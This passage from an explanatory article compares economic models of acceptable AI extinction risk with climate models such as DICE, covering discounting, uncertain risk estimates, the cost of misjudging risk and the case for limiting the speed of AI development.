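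Discounting can also make the same model permissive. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took over.

### Weaker inputs than in climate models

Climate economists can at least extrapolate from records of warmer and cooler years, but no comparable record exists for an AI catastrophe. Experts disagree almost completely about its probability, and Growiec and Prettner call choosing a figure "daunting". Estimates of the benefits are also guesses, since no already rich economy has grown by 10% a year for decades, let alone 30%.

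In the AI models, the optimal level of risk depends largely on the value assigned to human survival. Climate models do not need such a value. DICE, for example, takes population from a schedule fixed in advance, so no policy in the model can change whether people exist.

The answers therefore vary far more for AI risk than for warming. Most published estimates of optimal warming lie between about 1.5°C and 4°C, whereas the largest acceptable AI risk ranges from about 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner's model to 97% in Bostrom's.

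Mistakes also do more harm in Jones's first model than in DICE-2023. Welfare in DICE-2023 is nearly flat around the optimum, so holding warming to 2°C instead gives up only 0.2% of the present value of consumption. In Jones's model, suppose a planner with logarithmic utility believes the yearly extinction risk is 1% and runs the AI for 40 years, but the true risk is 2%. The chance of extinction is then 55%, and the expected loss is as bad as losing 78% of consumption for ever. If the planner instead refuses to run an AI whose risk really is 1%, society forgoes the equivalent of doubling its consumption.

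*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. It recommends limiting the speed of development and adjusting the limit as new evidence arrives. This works even if the regulator doesn't know how companies learn or how much risk they like to take. Going slowly preserves the chance to stop if the technology proves too dangerous. A government that has allowed too much warming can still change course, but evidence about AI risk is useful only if it arrives before an extinction.
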